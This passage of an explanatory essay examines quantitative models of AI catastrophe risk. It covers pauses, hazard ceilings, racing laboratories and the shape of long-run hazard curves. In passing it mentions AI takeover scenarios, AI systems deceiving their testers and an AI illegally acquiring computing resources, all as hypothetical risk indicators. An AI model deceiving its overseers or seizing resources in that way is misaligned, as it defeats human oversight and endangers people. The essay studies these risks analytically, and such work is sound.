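H = ∫₀¹ [h(F) · (dt/dF) + k(F)] · e^(−S) dF

Slower progress increases dt/dF, but it also gives S more time to grow before F reaches each level. These effects oppose each other, so the sign of the total effect depends on which is larger.

Gan takes the main numbers from the AI Futures Project's worked example, in which a full-speed takeoff lasts 18 months and has a 75 percent chance of ending in catastrophe. Gan assumes that full speed puts half of all compute into capability research and 5 percent into safety, and that state and step hazard contribute equally. Capability takes about 15 months to reach its halfway point, and three quarters of the hazard comes after that, in the last three months. The hazard rate rises from 0.5 percent a month at the start to 120 percent a month at the end.

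The rate of safety learning, σ, comes from a second judgment in the same example. The AI Futures Project thinks that having outside assessors estimate each company's risk, and the government cap it, would lower the probability of catastrophe to about 40 percent. Gan represents this regime as a 12-month pause at the start, during which safety research continues but compute stays constant. The pause adds a cumulative hazard of only 0.018, because the first model is not very dangerous. A 40 percent probability corresponds to a total cumulative hazard of 0.511, so the year's research must cut the remaining hazard from 1.386 to 0.493. This requires a σ of 0.086 a month, which means each month of research removes 8.3 percent of all later hazard.

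These inputs are all judgments or assumptions rather than measurements. The 75 and 40 percent are judgments by the AI Futures Project, and Gan assumed how a regulatory regime translates into a pause. Nobody has measured how much a month of safety research lowers the chance of losing control. According to the papers, Gan used Anthropic's Claude to derive and check the algebra, write the simulation code and edit the drafts, and then checked the output. The integral over capability and the fit to 40 percent are easy to verify by hand, but the larger simulations would be worth replicating independently.

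With these inputs, slowing down lowers the risk in the earlier example instead of raising it. If developers take twice as long over every level, the takeoff lasts 36 months, and without extra knowledge the risk rises from 75 to 87.5 percent. If safety research continues at its usual rate, the risk falls to about 43 percent. The state share is still two thirds because knowledge divides both kinds of hazard by the same factor. With the full-speed risk held at 75 percent, slowing down would add risk if the productivity of safety research were below about 30 percent of the fitted rate. These figures come from applying Gan's equations to a case the papers do not include.

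### When a month of delay helps

The benefit of a short pause depends on when it happens. If development afterwards continues exactly as it would have done, then:

hazard saved by one month = knowledge gained × hazard still ahead − hazard while waiting

At the start of the takeoff, the saving from pausing is 0.086 × 1.386 − 0.002, or 0.117. According to *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, the saving shrinks as the takeoff proceeds and becomes negative after 15.9 months. By then the current model is already dangerous to keep in use, and little future hazard remains for new knowledge to reduce. If the company moves its idle research compute into safety during the pause, it learns about twice as fast, but pausing still stops being useful after 16.7 months.

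Two changes to the assumptions can favour a later pause. Better models might make safety research more productive, and knowledge about weak models might not carry over fully to strong ones. Neither change matters much alone in the calibration. If productivity triples over the takeoff and half of all early knowledge becomes useless by the end, the best time to start a 12-month pause moves from the beginning to month 9.2. A pause at that point reduces the risk to 27 percent, compared with 30 percent for an immediate pause.

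The paper also covers the case where safety research achieves nothing. Limiting capability research to 7.7 percent of compute then delays the end of the takeoff by a year and raises the risk from 75 to about 80 percent, because the company spends longer at every level. But a complete 12-month pause at the start lowers the risk from 75 to about 70 percent. Compute quadruples during the pause, so the company resumes at twice its earlier speed and passes more quickly through the later levels, where state hazard is high. The pause adds 0.028 to the cumulative hazard, but the faster passage reduces it by 0.201.

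This is a strange argument for a pause, since many people worry about that burst of speed. The argument works only because the model makes step hazard proportional to speed. If rushing makes each step more dangerous, the burst could add more risk than it avoids. A pause that begins after month 12.8 raises the risk even if rushing doesn't make each step more dangerous.

Capping the monthly hazard can also raise the total risk. When research is weak, a company has to slow down for a very long time to stay under the cap, and a low hazard over many months can add up to more than a high one over a few. If research is a quarter as productive as the fitted value, and the full-speed risk is still set at 75 percent, a cap of 4.9 percent a month raises the total risk to 95 percent and delays development by 52 months.

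### From 75 percent to 8 percent

The best-known number in *Risk Ceilings* is probably its 8 percent risk of catastrophe, compared with 75 percent at full speed. The 8 percent comes from a plan in which the company uses all its compute for safety research for a year and does not advance its models. It then follows the original 18-month schedule, reaching every milestone exactly one year late. Because compute has quadrupled in the meantime, the schedule takes 12.5 percent of compute instead of 50, and the other 87.5 percent goes to safety.

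The plan must meet two constraints. The hazard may never exceed 4.9 percent a month, or about 1.6 percent for each of three companies, and no milestone may be more than 12 months late, so that a foreign rival cannot overtake the leader. Without safety knowledge, the final model's state hazard would be 282 percent a month, 57 times the ceiling. Reducing it to the ceiling takes 5.8 halvings. With all compute devoted to safety research, each halving takes 2.9 months, so the reduction takes 17.2 of the 30 months that the constraints allow. If safety research were less than 57 percent (17.2/30) as productive as the fitted value, no plan could meet both constraints.

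Learning first works if productivity is at least 69 percent of the fitted value. At that minimum, the plan leaves a risk of 8 percent, while going at full speed with the same hazards would carry a risk of about 88 percent. At the fitted value, the risks are 2 percent for learning first and 75 percent for full speed. The usual comparison of 8 percent with 75 percent therefore mixes two productivities.

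Customers receive nothing until the takeoff ends after 30 months, which reduces the value of AI services over five years by 13 percent. If safety research is known to be at least as productive as the fitted value, the company can limit learning to 7.5 months and serve customers during development. The reduction is then 4.1 percent, and the risk is again 8 percent.

The result also depends on knowledge from the first model protecting all later ones. If half of that knowledge became useless by the end of the takeoff, the plan would need productivity to be 107 percent of the fitted value. The result also assumes that the company obeys, that compute keeps growing while customers pay for none of it, and that the danger ends when the takeoff does. It depends heavily on the last assumption, which in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model means setting the hazard to zero after a certain level of technology.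 They thought this drop to zero needed an explanation.

Many people would reject the starting figure of 75 percent. *Risk Ceilings* cites Samotsvety Forecasting's estimate of a 25 percent chance of a misaligned AI takeover by 2100, and surveys in which the median AI researcher gave 5 to 10 percent. It therefore repeats the calculation with full-speed risks of 25, 10 and 5 percent, assuming each time that the regulatory regime cuts the cumulative hazard in the same proportion. The required productivities remain 57 and 69 percent. The ceilings in the table come from the paper, and the other results follow from scaling its cumulative hazard.

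| Risk at full speed | Matching ceiling per month | Twice the time, no extra knowledge | Twice the time, knowledge at the fitted rate | Learning first, at minimum productivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 4.9% | 87.5% | 43% | 8% |
| 25% | 1.0% | 35% | 11% | 1.7% |
| 10% | 0.4% | 15% | 4% | 0.6% |
| 5% | 0.2% | 7% | 2% | 0.3% |

The required productivities stay the same because lowering every hazard and the ceiling by the same factor leaves their ratios unchanged. The test therefore shows that the plan doesn't depend on an extreme view of the total danger. It provides no evidence about the productivity of safety research, which the calculation assumes is the same in every row. A regulator who believed in a 5 percent risk might also see little reason for a ceiling as strict as 0.2 percent a month.

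A less drastic option is to take compute for safety from customers and leave capability research alone. Every model then arrives on its original date, so only S changes, not the time spent at each level. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, this lowers the risk from 75 to 51 percent, or from 25 to 14 percent. These figures assume that customers give up 11.5 percent of the value of services during the takeoff and that the company spends most heavily on safety early on, because knowledge gained early protects more of the later development.

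At a comparable allocation, each unit of compute for safety cuts 25 percent more hazard if it comes from capability research than if it comes from customers, because the delay gives knowledge more time to build up. But customers then wait longer for better models and for the compute that research would release after the takeoff. The paper finds that the compute for safety should come from customers if they can use more than 63.5 percent of all compute after the takeoff. Below that share, finishing the takeoff early is worth less to them, and taking some of the compute from capability research as well sacrifices less than taking it all from customers.

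### Several laboratories with one shared hazard

A single company that followed these plans would bear all the costs of going slowly, but the danger also depends on its competitors. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models three companies that each choose how much compute to put into capability research. A catastrophe caused by any of them destroys the value of all three. Each company's cumulative hazard counts for a third of the total, so the total is 1.386 if they all go at full speed:

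H for the industry = (H₁ + H₂ + H₃)/3

A company that slows down therefore reduces only its own third of the hazard. It also gives up some chance of winning a commercial prize, such as market leadership, which tends to go to the company that finishes first. Gan calculates how much another month of delay must reduce cumulative hazard before a company will accept it. Under a rule that binds all three companies, the required reduction is 0.0025, which offsets receiving profits a month later. A company acting alone requires three times as much, 0.0075, because it counts only a third of the hazard that it adds. Competition for the prize adds another 0.075, for a total of about 0.083.

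The table gives the results when the companies keep 5 percent of compute in safety research.

| Arrangement | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Four or five companies race | 14.6 months | 81% |
| Three companies race | 18 months | 75% |
| Two companies race | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Three companies, but speed does not affect who wins the prize | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule with at most 12 months of delay | 30 months | 47% |
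| Common rule without a deadline | 69 months | 6% |

More companies make the race faster, although in these rows an extra company does not add hazard at a given speed. If each extra company brought its own hazard, total risk would also rise with the number of companies in every case Gan calculated, though each company might then put less compute into research.

Restraint by one company reduces risk much less than a common rule does. If one of the three companies slows to the pace of the common rule, the other two reduce their research share only from 50 to 35 percent, and the total risk falls from 75 to 57 percent. The careful company still faces that 57 percent risk, even though its own systems would cause only about 2 percent of the remaining catastrophes.

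In this model, open-source development removes the incentive to race, provided every company publishes every finding immediately. No company can then get ahead, and each company's research advances all the others, so each takes the whole hazard into account. Real companies publish late and keep some work private, which restores part of the incentive to race. The model also leaves out foreign rivals, who could read the same publications.

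The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed in September 2026, commits them to safety controls and audits but doesn't limit how fast they develop AI. Gan estimates that if such audits raised the share of compute in safety research from 5 to 25 percent, the risk of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 53.6 percent. It would fall further if the companies didn't respond to safer conditions by putting 75 percent of their compute into capability research. A common rule with the same safety share would reduce the risk to 4.1 percent.

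Gan assumes the strength of the competition in these results, adjusting it until three companies choose the 50 percent research share in the AI Futures Project's scenario, so the model cannot show that real companies race because of the prize. The effect attributed to the prize also depends on the level of danger. Removing the prize for speed closes 91 percent of the gap between racing and the common rule when the full-speed risk is 75 percent, and 69 percent when it is 25 percent. If each company first had to count all the hazard it causes, then removing the prize would close only 39 and 20 percent of the gap, respectively. The common rule is still safer than a race in both cases, with risks of 6 percent against 75 and 4 percent against 25.

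When countries slow down AI development, they can shift the danger as well as reduce it. In Gan's model of an international pause, the follower is six months behind and would need 12 months to catch up with a leader that stopped. Two years into the pause, the same catch-up would take only 5.7 months because compute keeps growing. This makes a secret breakout harder to answer in time, and in the main example the two countries can sustain an agreement for only 18.9 months, or 25.5 months if both also commit to verified safety research.

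If only the leading country puts a monthly ceiling on its hazard, it becomes less likely to cause a catastrophe, but the world becomes more likely to suffer one. The ceiling slows the leader most near the end of the takeoff, which gives the follower time to catch up at a high level of capability, where systems are most dangerous. Gan also assumes that the follower's safety research is only half as productive as the leader's. In the calibration, minimum compute shares for safety and customers avoid raising the world's risk in this way because they spread the delay over the whole takeoff.

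## How much the assumed shape of the hazard decides the answer

Gan's calculations cover a few years and set the hazard to zero when the takeoff ends. Over longer periods, a forecaster has to assume how the hazard will change, and that assumption can affect the answer more than any estimate of the current hazard.

Suppose the cumulative hazard of catastrophe over the next century is 0.1, which gives a 9.5 percent probability of catastrophe in that century. If every later century is just as dangerous, the hazard over ten centuries adds up to 1, and the probability of catastrophe in that period is 63 percent. If the hazard instead drops to 0.001 per century after the first, the ten-century total is 0.109, and the probability is about 10 percent. The table adds other invented curves that give the same 9.5 percent for the first century.

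| Hazard after the first century | Catastrophe within two centuries | Catastrophe within ten centuries |
|---|---|---|
| Drops to 0.1% a century | 9.6% | 10.3% |
| Halves every century | 13.9% | 18.1% |
| Constant, but nobody knows its level | 17.4% | 51% |
| Constant at 10% a century | 18.1% | 63% |
| Doubles every century | 25.9% | Over 99.9% |

An unknown constant hazard gives a lower figure than a known one because each quiet century is evidence that the hazard is low. (The calculation uses an exponential distribution with a mean of 10.5 percent a century.)

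The sharp drop corresponds to what writers on existential risk call the "time of perils" hypothesis, in which humanity faces a temporary period of high risk and is safe for a very long time if it survives it. The curves in the table differ by less than a factor of three within two centuries, but within ten centuries they cover almost the whole range from 10 to 100 percent.

### A thousand-year forecast under three structures

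Alfredo Sepulveda-Jimenez tests this by asking how likely human civilisation is to suffer an unrecoverable collapse within 1,000 years, a question he calls deliberately ill-posed. He compares a time of perils with two other structures. One is a Markov chain, in which the world moves between stages at fixed rates until it falls into one of several kinds of collapse. The other is a causal model, in which the hazard depends on how technological capability and governance develop.

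Before looking at any forecasts, Sepulveda-Jimenez gives each hazard rate a prior, which is a range of possible values, each with a weight. The priors are correlated through a single common factor that moves all the rates up or down together, much like the unknown Z in the model of warnings.

Observation can constrain only the rate of natural catastrophes. *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* bounds the natural extinction rate using only the fact that our species has existed for at least 200,000 years. If the rate were 1 in 14,000 a year, the chance of surviving that long would be less than one in a million. At 1 in 87,000 a year, that chance would be 10 percent, and the risk of extinction over a thousand years would be 1.1 percent.

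Several writers object that nobody could observe a past in which everybody died, so the record makes the world look safer than it is. Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, argues that there is no such bias. Even if he is right, the bound covers only dangers that already existed in prehistory, which excludes nuclear war and AI.

For those, Sepulveda-Jimenez uses forecasts of extinction by 2100 from the Existential-Risk Persuasion Tournament. The tournament brought together superforecasters and experts on particular risks from June to October 2022, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. Grilo (2024), in *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions*, found that 5 of 157 forecasters in the tournament put the probability of extinction at exactly zero. A model that works with the logarithms of rates cannot use a zero, so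 the modeller has to decide what those forecasters meant.

The forecasts are also about extinction, whereas the model is about unrecoverable collapse, which could leave many people alive. A 1 percent probability of extinction implies a 2 percent probability of collapse if half of all unrecoverable collapses end in extinction, but 10 percent if only one in ten does. Sepulveda-Jimenez represents the link between collapse and extinction with a parameter and finds that the data hardly move the result away from the prior.

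The answer also depends on how collapse is defined. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) defines it as a large and persistent decline in the capacities that sustain global civilisation, without giving a numerical threshold. It also separates long-lasting collapses from irreversible ones. Suppose collapses of any kind have a hazard of 10 percent a century, societies recover from nine out of ten, and recovery restores the old hazard. The chance of at least one collapse in a thousand years is then 63 percent, but the chance of an unrecoverable one is 9.5 percent. Anyone estimating the chance of recovery after a collapse has already happened is conditioning on a different event and has to say so.

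The median estimate of existential risk over a thousand years ranges from about 1 percent in the "post-alignment" version to about 49 percent in the causal model's "observational" version. These correspond to average hazards of 0.1 and 6.7 percent a century. The spread between models is wider than the uncertainty within any one of them. Sepulveda-Jimenez concludes that a single published figure for long-term existential risk depends mostly on the model structure its author chose and shouldn't be read as a measurement.

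The general conclusion is convincing, but the range from 1 to 49 percent probably overstates the effect of the hazard's shape alone. The "post-alignment" label suggests that the low figure is conditional on alignment having succeeded. If so, the two ends of the range differ partly because they rest on different assumptions about alignment. Both figures are also medians, which can be far below the average probability, as in Bates's simulations.

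The three structures also overlap. A Markov chain with one dangerous stage and one safe stage is a time of perils whose end date is random. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) builds a model of this type to ask whether faster science is worth its dangers. In the model, the period of danger from engineered pandemics lasts until civilisation collapses for some other reason or until something, most likely AI, transforms the economy. Superforecasters in the tournament gave such a transformation a median probability of 2.75 percent, and AI experts gave it 25 percent.

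If those forecasts run to 2100 and the transformation has a constant rate, the average wait for it is about 2,800 years on the superforecasters' view and 270 on the experts'. Suppose there is also a hypothetical hazard of 10 percent a century that lasts until the transformation ends it. The chance of catastrophe within a thousand years is then 55 percent for superforecasters and 21 percent for AI experts. The experts' risk is lower because they expect the transformation sooner. This result assumes that the transformation ends the danger, but it might instead start a worse period.

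Lindqvist (2022) notes in *Phase-type models for competing risks, with emphasis on identifiability issues* that different chains of hidden stages can produce exactly the same distribution of outcomes. In the simplest case, a world that moves between two stages with equal hazards looks the same as a world with only one stage. So even a perfect record of many collapses might not reveal which stages exist.

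### What surviving so far can prove

Our chance of surviving the past century was 90.5 percent under a theory with a cumulative hazard of 10 percent for that century, and 99.9 percent under a theory with a cumulative hazard of 0.1 percent. Our survival therefore shifts the odds between the two theories by a factor of only 1.1, and a tenfold shift would take 23 centuries without a catastrophe.

If two theories imply the same past hazard and differ only about the future, survival doesn't change the odds between them, because the probability of having survived until now depends only on the hazard accumulated so far. Every curve in the first table could follow the same history.

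Medical statisticians face a milder version of this problem with "cure models", which assume that some patients will never have the event under study. Putter and Andersen (2026), in *No cure for cure models*, object that these models depend on finding a plateau at the far end of a survival curve, where few patients remain and the data are unreliable. They prefer to estimate how often each event happens within the observed period. The time of perils hypothesis also predicts a plateau, but there are no data on it because it lies entirely in the future.

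Extrapolating from smaller disasters still requires choosing a curve. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal extends a trend in the size of terrorist attacks until it reaches the whole human population, and gets a 3 in a billion chance of extinction by terrorism in the next 50 years. The trend holds over three orders of magnitude, and the extrapolation covers another seven. A very slight downward curve in the line would change the answer by a factor of about a thousand.

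### First events cannot reveal dependence

The probability of A given B depends on the shape of each hazard and on whether the causes of A and B are linked. A record of first events alone cannot show whether they are linked.

Tsiatis (1975), in *A Nonidentifiability Aspect of the Problem of Competing Risks*, considers an animal that can die of several causes. He distinguishes the "crude" probability of dying from each cause when all are present from the "net" probability of dying from it if it acted alone. He proved that some set of independent causes always reproduces the crude probabilities exactly, so even a perfect fit between the data and a model with independent causes is no evidence that the causes are independent.

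In his example, two causes have constant hazards of 0.1 and 0.2 when each acts alone, but the chance of surviving both to times t₁ and t₂ includes a term that links them:

P(surviving cause 1 to t₁ and cause 2 to t₂) = e^(−0.1t₁ − 0.2t₂ − θt₁t₂)

With θ = 0.02, the longer an animal would have escaped cause 2, the higher its hazard from cause 1. If researchers eliminated cause 2, 36.8 percent of the animals would survive to time 10. But in the original data the hazard from cause 1 is 0.1 + 0.02t, which accumulates to 2 by time 10, so researchers who assumed independence would predict that only 13.5 percent survive.

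The same thing happens with catastrophes. In the earlier example of shared uncertainty, A and B each had an average cumulative hazard of 1, and the same unknown factor multiplied both. The chance that at least one happens is two thirds, and each is equally likely to come first. Two independent causes with suitably declining hazards give the same probabilities at every date in the period. Yet if neither event affects the other, the probability of A given B is 67 percent with the shared factor and 42 percent with independent causes.

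We could distinguish these cases with data on what happens after B, but nobody will ever collect those data if B ends AI development. Tsiatis also assumed perfect knowledge of the crude probabilities, which requires observing the deaths of many animals. We have only one world, so we can observe at most one date and one cause of catastrophe.

*The identifiability of the competing risks model* (Heckman and Honoré, 1989) gives conditions under which measured differences between subjects can be used to recover the link between causes. Intuitively, patients with almost no risk from cause 2 show what cause 1 does alone. Applying this to AI would require many separate worlds, some with powerful AI and almost no danger of a pandemic. Countries and companies differ, but they can't stand in for separate worlds because they share the consequences of a global catastrophe.

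Bounds on the answer are still possible without such data. Take the earlier hazards of 1 percent a month for A and 2 percent for B over five years. A comes first in 27.8 percent of cases, B comes first in 55.6 percent, and neither happens in the rest. Now suppose that removing B leaves the timing of A unchanged. A still happens in the 27.8 percent of cases where it came first. Where B came first, A might follow within the five years in anywhere from none to all of the cases. The chance of A without B therefore lies between 27.8 and 83.5 percent. Assuming independence gives 45 percent, but data on which event came first cannot narrow the range, however many cases are observed.

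The cause share avoids this problem because it can be calculated from each cause's hazard and cumulative incidence alone. *Semiparametric regression and risk prediction with competing risks data* (Bakoyannis, Zhang and Yiannoutsos, 2020) lists these as the basic quantities that competing risks data can identify. A forecaster of two AI catastrophes can therefore more easily defend a claim about which would come first than a claim about what would happen if one were eliminated.

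### Can evidence settle the probability at all?

The LessWrong essay *Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities* calls a probability canonical if every reasonable scientific framework reaches about the same value from the available evidence. The chance of a large asteroid impact qualifies even though nobody has seen one, because astronomers agree on the mechanics of orbits and each new observation narrows the estimate. The essay argues that the chance of an AI catastrophe does not qualify, because people disagree about the mechanism itself. If two theories predict the same history up to the catastrophe, nothing observed before it can help us choose between them.

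Averaging over many theories does not remove the problem. Suppose the high-risk theories give a 50 percent chance of catastrophe and the low-risk ones give 1 percent. Someone who starts with odds of 10 to 1 in favour of the high-risk theories gets an average of about 45 percent, and someone with the opposite odds gets about 5 percent. If the evidence fits both groups of theories equally well, these averages will never converge. The essay bounds the gap by how hard it is to translate one framework into the other, so it doesn't conclude that all estimates are equally good.

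New evidence can even widen the gap. If an AI model finds many unknown software flaws, one person may conclude that capabilities are growing faster than control, while another expects the news to prompt regulators to act. If each doubles the odds they give their own view, the averages move to 48 and 3 percent. The break-in at Hugging Face divided people in a similar way.

A critic quoted with *Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities* imagines aliens who see a moon-sized meteor heading for their planet. They have never seen such an impact, but they know enough physics to predict the result. The critic thinks that ordinary knowledge of algorithms, economics and politics could likewise settle the question of AI for an ideal reasoner. The essay's author accepts the meteor example, but replies that the aliens agree on the mechanism, and that more facts about the economy don't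 help if both sides' theories predict them equally well.

The critic's argument is stronger for disputes about the next few years. The two theories fit the evidence equally well only if someone has built them to agree on everything observed so far. Real theories of AI risk make different predictions about many smaller things, such as how often systems deceive their testers. The author concedes that some frameworks predict some of these things more accurately than others. The essay's argument is much stronger for a hazard several centuries away, because few observations today bear on it. Decisive evidence is also hard to find in practice. After sceptics and worried forecasters had debated for eight weeks, the sceptics' median was still 0.12 percent and the worried forecasters' was still 20 percent.

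The essay's other argument is that no finite simulation can confirm an existential catastrophe, defined as a permanent loss of humanity's potential, because recovery might come one step after the simulation stops. This is true, but a forecaster can avoid most of the difficulty by asking instead whether society recovers within 500 years. The error from this slight change in the question is small compared with the gap between 0.12 and 20 percent.

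The author's proposed remedy is for people with rival theories to agree in advance on an observable precursor, such as an AI system illegally acquiring $100 million of computing resources, and on what it would mean. If both sides in the example agreed that some test result was a hundred times more likely under the low-risk theories, the averages would fall from 45 and 5 percent to 5 and 1 percent.

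### Risks nobody has listed

Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, reaches a similar doubt from the structure of the models. He uses the economists Knight and Keynes's distinction between risk, where the odds are known, and uncertainty, where they are unknown or undefined. He criticizes a model by Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne in which humanity survives if any one of four barriers holds: science cannot produce extremely powerful AI, people ban it, it has safe goals, or people can detect and disable dangerous systems. Somebody who knows nothing might give each barrier a 50 percent chance of holding if the earlier ones fail, which makes the probability that all four fail 6.25 percent.

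Grossi points out that the best way to oversee powerful AI may be with other AI, which works only if alignment has succeeded. He therefore splits oversight into methods that need aligned AI and methods that don't, and divides oversight's 50 percent chance of success equally between them. If alignment fails, only the methods that don't need aligned AI can work, so oversight has a 25 percent chance of success and the risk of doom rises to 9.4 percent. He calls this an increase of roughly 33 percent, but it is 50 percent. When he adds a kind of oversight that depends on a ban, the risk rises to 10.4 percent.

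Unknown barriers lower the risk instead. Adding a catch-all category for survival stories that nobody has thought of, also at 50 percent, halves the original risk to 3.1 percent. If that category contains four separate stories, each at 50 percent, the risk is 0.39 percent. So a modeller professing the same ignorance can get anything from 0.39 to 10.4 percent, depending on how finely they divide the possibilities.

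Even Grossi's refinement is optional. If the methods that do not need aligned AI can succeed only when alignment fails, as the original model's definitions imply, then their 25 percent chance of success falls entirely in the half of cases where alignment fails. They therefore succeed in 50 percent of those cases, and the risk is again 6.25 percent. This strengthens his case against assigning 50 percent to whatever one knows nothing about, a rule he calls controversial.

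Barriers can also weaken each other. Grossi imagines a warning that leads to a ban, after which research loses its funding. If somebody builds powerful AI anyway, the people who have to control it will know less than they would have without the ban. The model treats the ban and the oversight as separate steps, so it cannot represent a failed attempt at one damaging the other. A modeller who anticipated this effect could add it as another branch.

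### Why a falling hazard needs an argument

People still have to make decisions when the shape of the hazard is uncertain. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) compares AI with the space shuttle Challenger, whose engineers had no large statistical trials when they warned against the launch. Cost-benefit analysis often has to use imprecise, contested probabilities, and doing nothing is also a choice. This is a good answer to people who demand reliable frequencies before they will act, but it does not justify any particular hazard curve. A rough probability extrapolated over ten centuries can be wrong by far more than one for a single launch.

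The philosopher David Thorstad therefore asks people who assume a falling hazard to argue for it. Many of them also believe that technology creates most of the danger and is advancing quickly, which would suggest a rising hazard. *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* points out that the hazard falls in a model by Leopold Aschenbrenner because the model assumes that safety research reduces risk exponentially and does so fast enough. The economic account from the previous section, in which richer societies buy more safety, is the kind of argument Thorstad wants. It is still unclear whether real governments would behave like the planner in that account.

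Richard Yetter-Chappell replies that the time of perils doesn't have to be probable. If it is true, the future could be enormously long, so even a 1 percent chance of that makes the stakes very high. Thorstad quotes him in Reflective Altruism's *Epistemics (Part 10)* and calls this the "nontrivial probability gambit", because it assigns a probability to a strong claim without providing significant new evidence for it.

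The assumed shape of the hazard matters more for some forecasts than for others. With a constant hazard of 10 percent a century, humanity lasts another ten centuries on average. If the hazard drops to 0.1 percent after the first century, the average is about 906 centuries. Giving that drop a 1 percent chance raises the overall average from 10 to 19 centuries, so a scenario with an almost arbitrary 1 percent probability accounts for nearly half the expected future. Including that scenario lowers the chance of catastrophe within a thousand years only from 63.2 to 62.7 percent. Thorstad's demand is therefore most pressing when somebody uses the expected length of the future to decide what to fund.

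Other assumed curves should need justification too, including a constant one. If the natural extinction rate is no higher than 1 in 87,000 a year, the risk is at most about 0.1 percent a century. Anyone who believes that the hazard is now 10 percent a century therefore thinks that it has risen almost a hundredfold, and needs a reason to expect it to stay there.

### Finding the assumption that changes the decision

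The usual way to find out which assumptions matter is a sensitivity analysis, which changes the inputs and records the effect on the result. *Projections of Earth's Technosphere* (2026) does this for a model in which civilisations collapse and recover, varying one parameter at a time in seven futures prone to collapse. In one of these futures, the hazard from outside events matters most because resource depletion is not the main cause of collapse.

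Varying one parameter at a time can miss how parameters interact. Suppose the dangerous period lasts one century, with a hazard of 1 percent per century and no risk afterwards. Raising the hazard to 10 percent raises the total risk from 1 to 9.5 percent, and so does lengthening the period to ten centuries. Doing both raises it to 63 percent. But trying every combination soon takes a lot of computation. *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* (2024) also describes this difficulty. Ten parameters at three levels each give 59,049 combinations, while changing one at a time takes 21 runs.

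Both methods test the structure only if the modeller writes down several structures and runs them all. For two AI catastrophes, these should include equal and unequal exponents on compute, a hazard that levels off, and a shared unknown factor. Changing the structure can affect the answer as much as changing the inputs, as Bates found when he turned Carlsmith's steps into a race.

A range may convey the uncertainty more accurately than an average of the results. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, recommends replacing a single probability with two numbers, Belief and Plausibility. Belief measures how far the evidence supports an outcome, and Plausibility measures how far the evidence leaves it possible. If 20 percent of the weight of evidence points to catastrophe, 30 percent points against it and the remaining 50 percent is consistent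 with either, Belief is 20 percent and Plausibility is 70 percent. Such a range shows how much is uncertain, but it may be too wide to guide a choice.

A useful next step is to find the value at which the choice changes. Suppose a government can halve either this century's hazard, which is 10 percent, or the hazard of the following nine centuries. The table shows the risk over a thousand years.

| Later hazard per century | No measure | Halve this century's hazard | Halve later hazards |
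|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10.3% | 5.7% | 9.9% |
| 1.1% | 18.1% | 13.9% | 13.9% |
| 10% | 63.2% | 61.3% | 42.3% |

The government should act on the present danger if the later hazard is below 1.1 percent a century, and on the later dangers if it is above that. Advisers who put the thousand-year risk at 20 and 60 percent would give the same advice, because both figures imply a later hazard above 1.1 percent, but advisers who put it at 15 and 20 percent would disagree. The comparison assumes that both measures cost the same, but a policy that works for nine centuries is presumably much harder to design than one that works for one.
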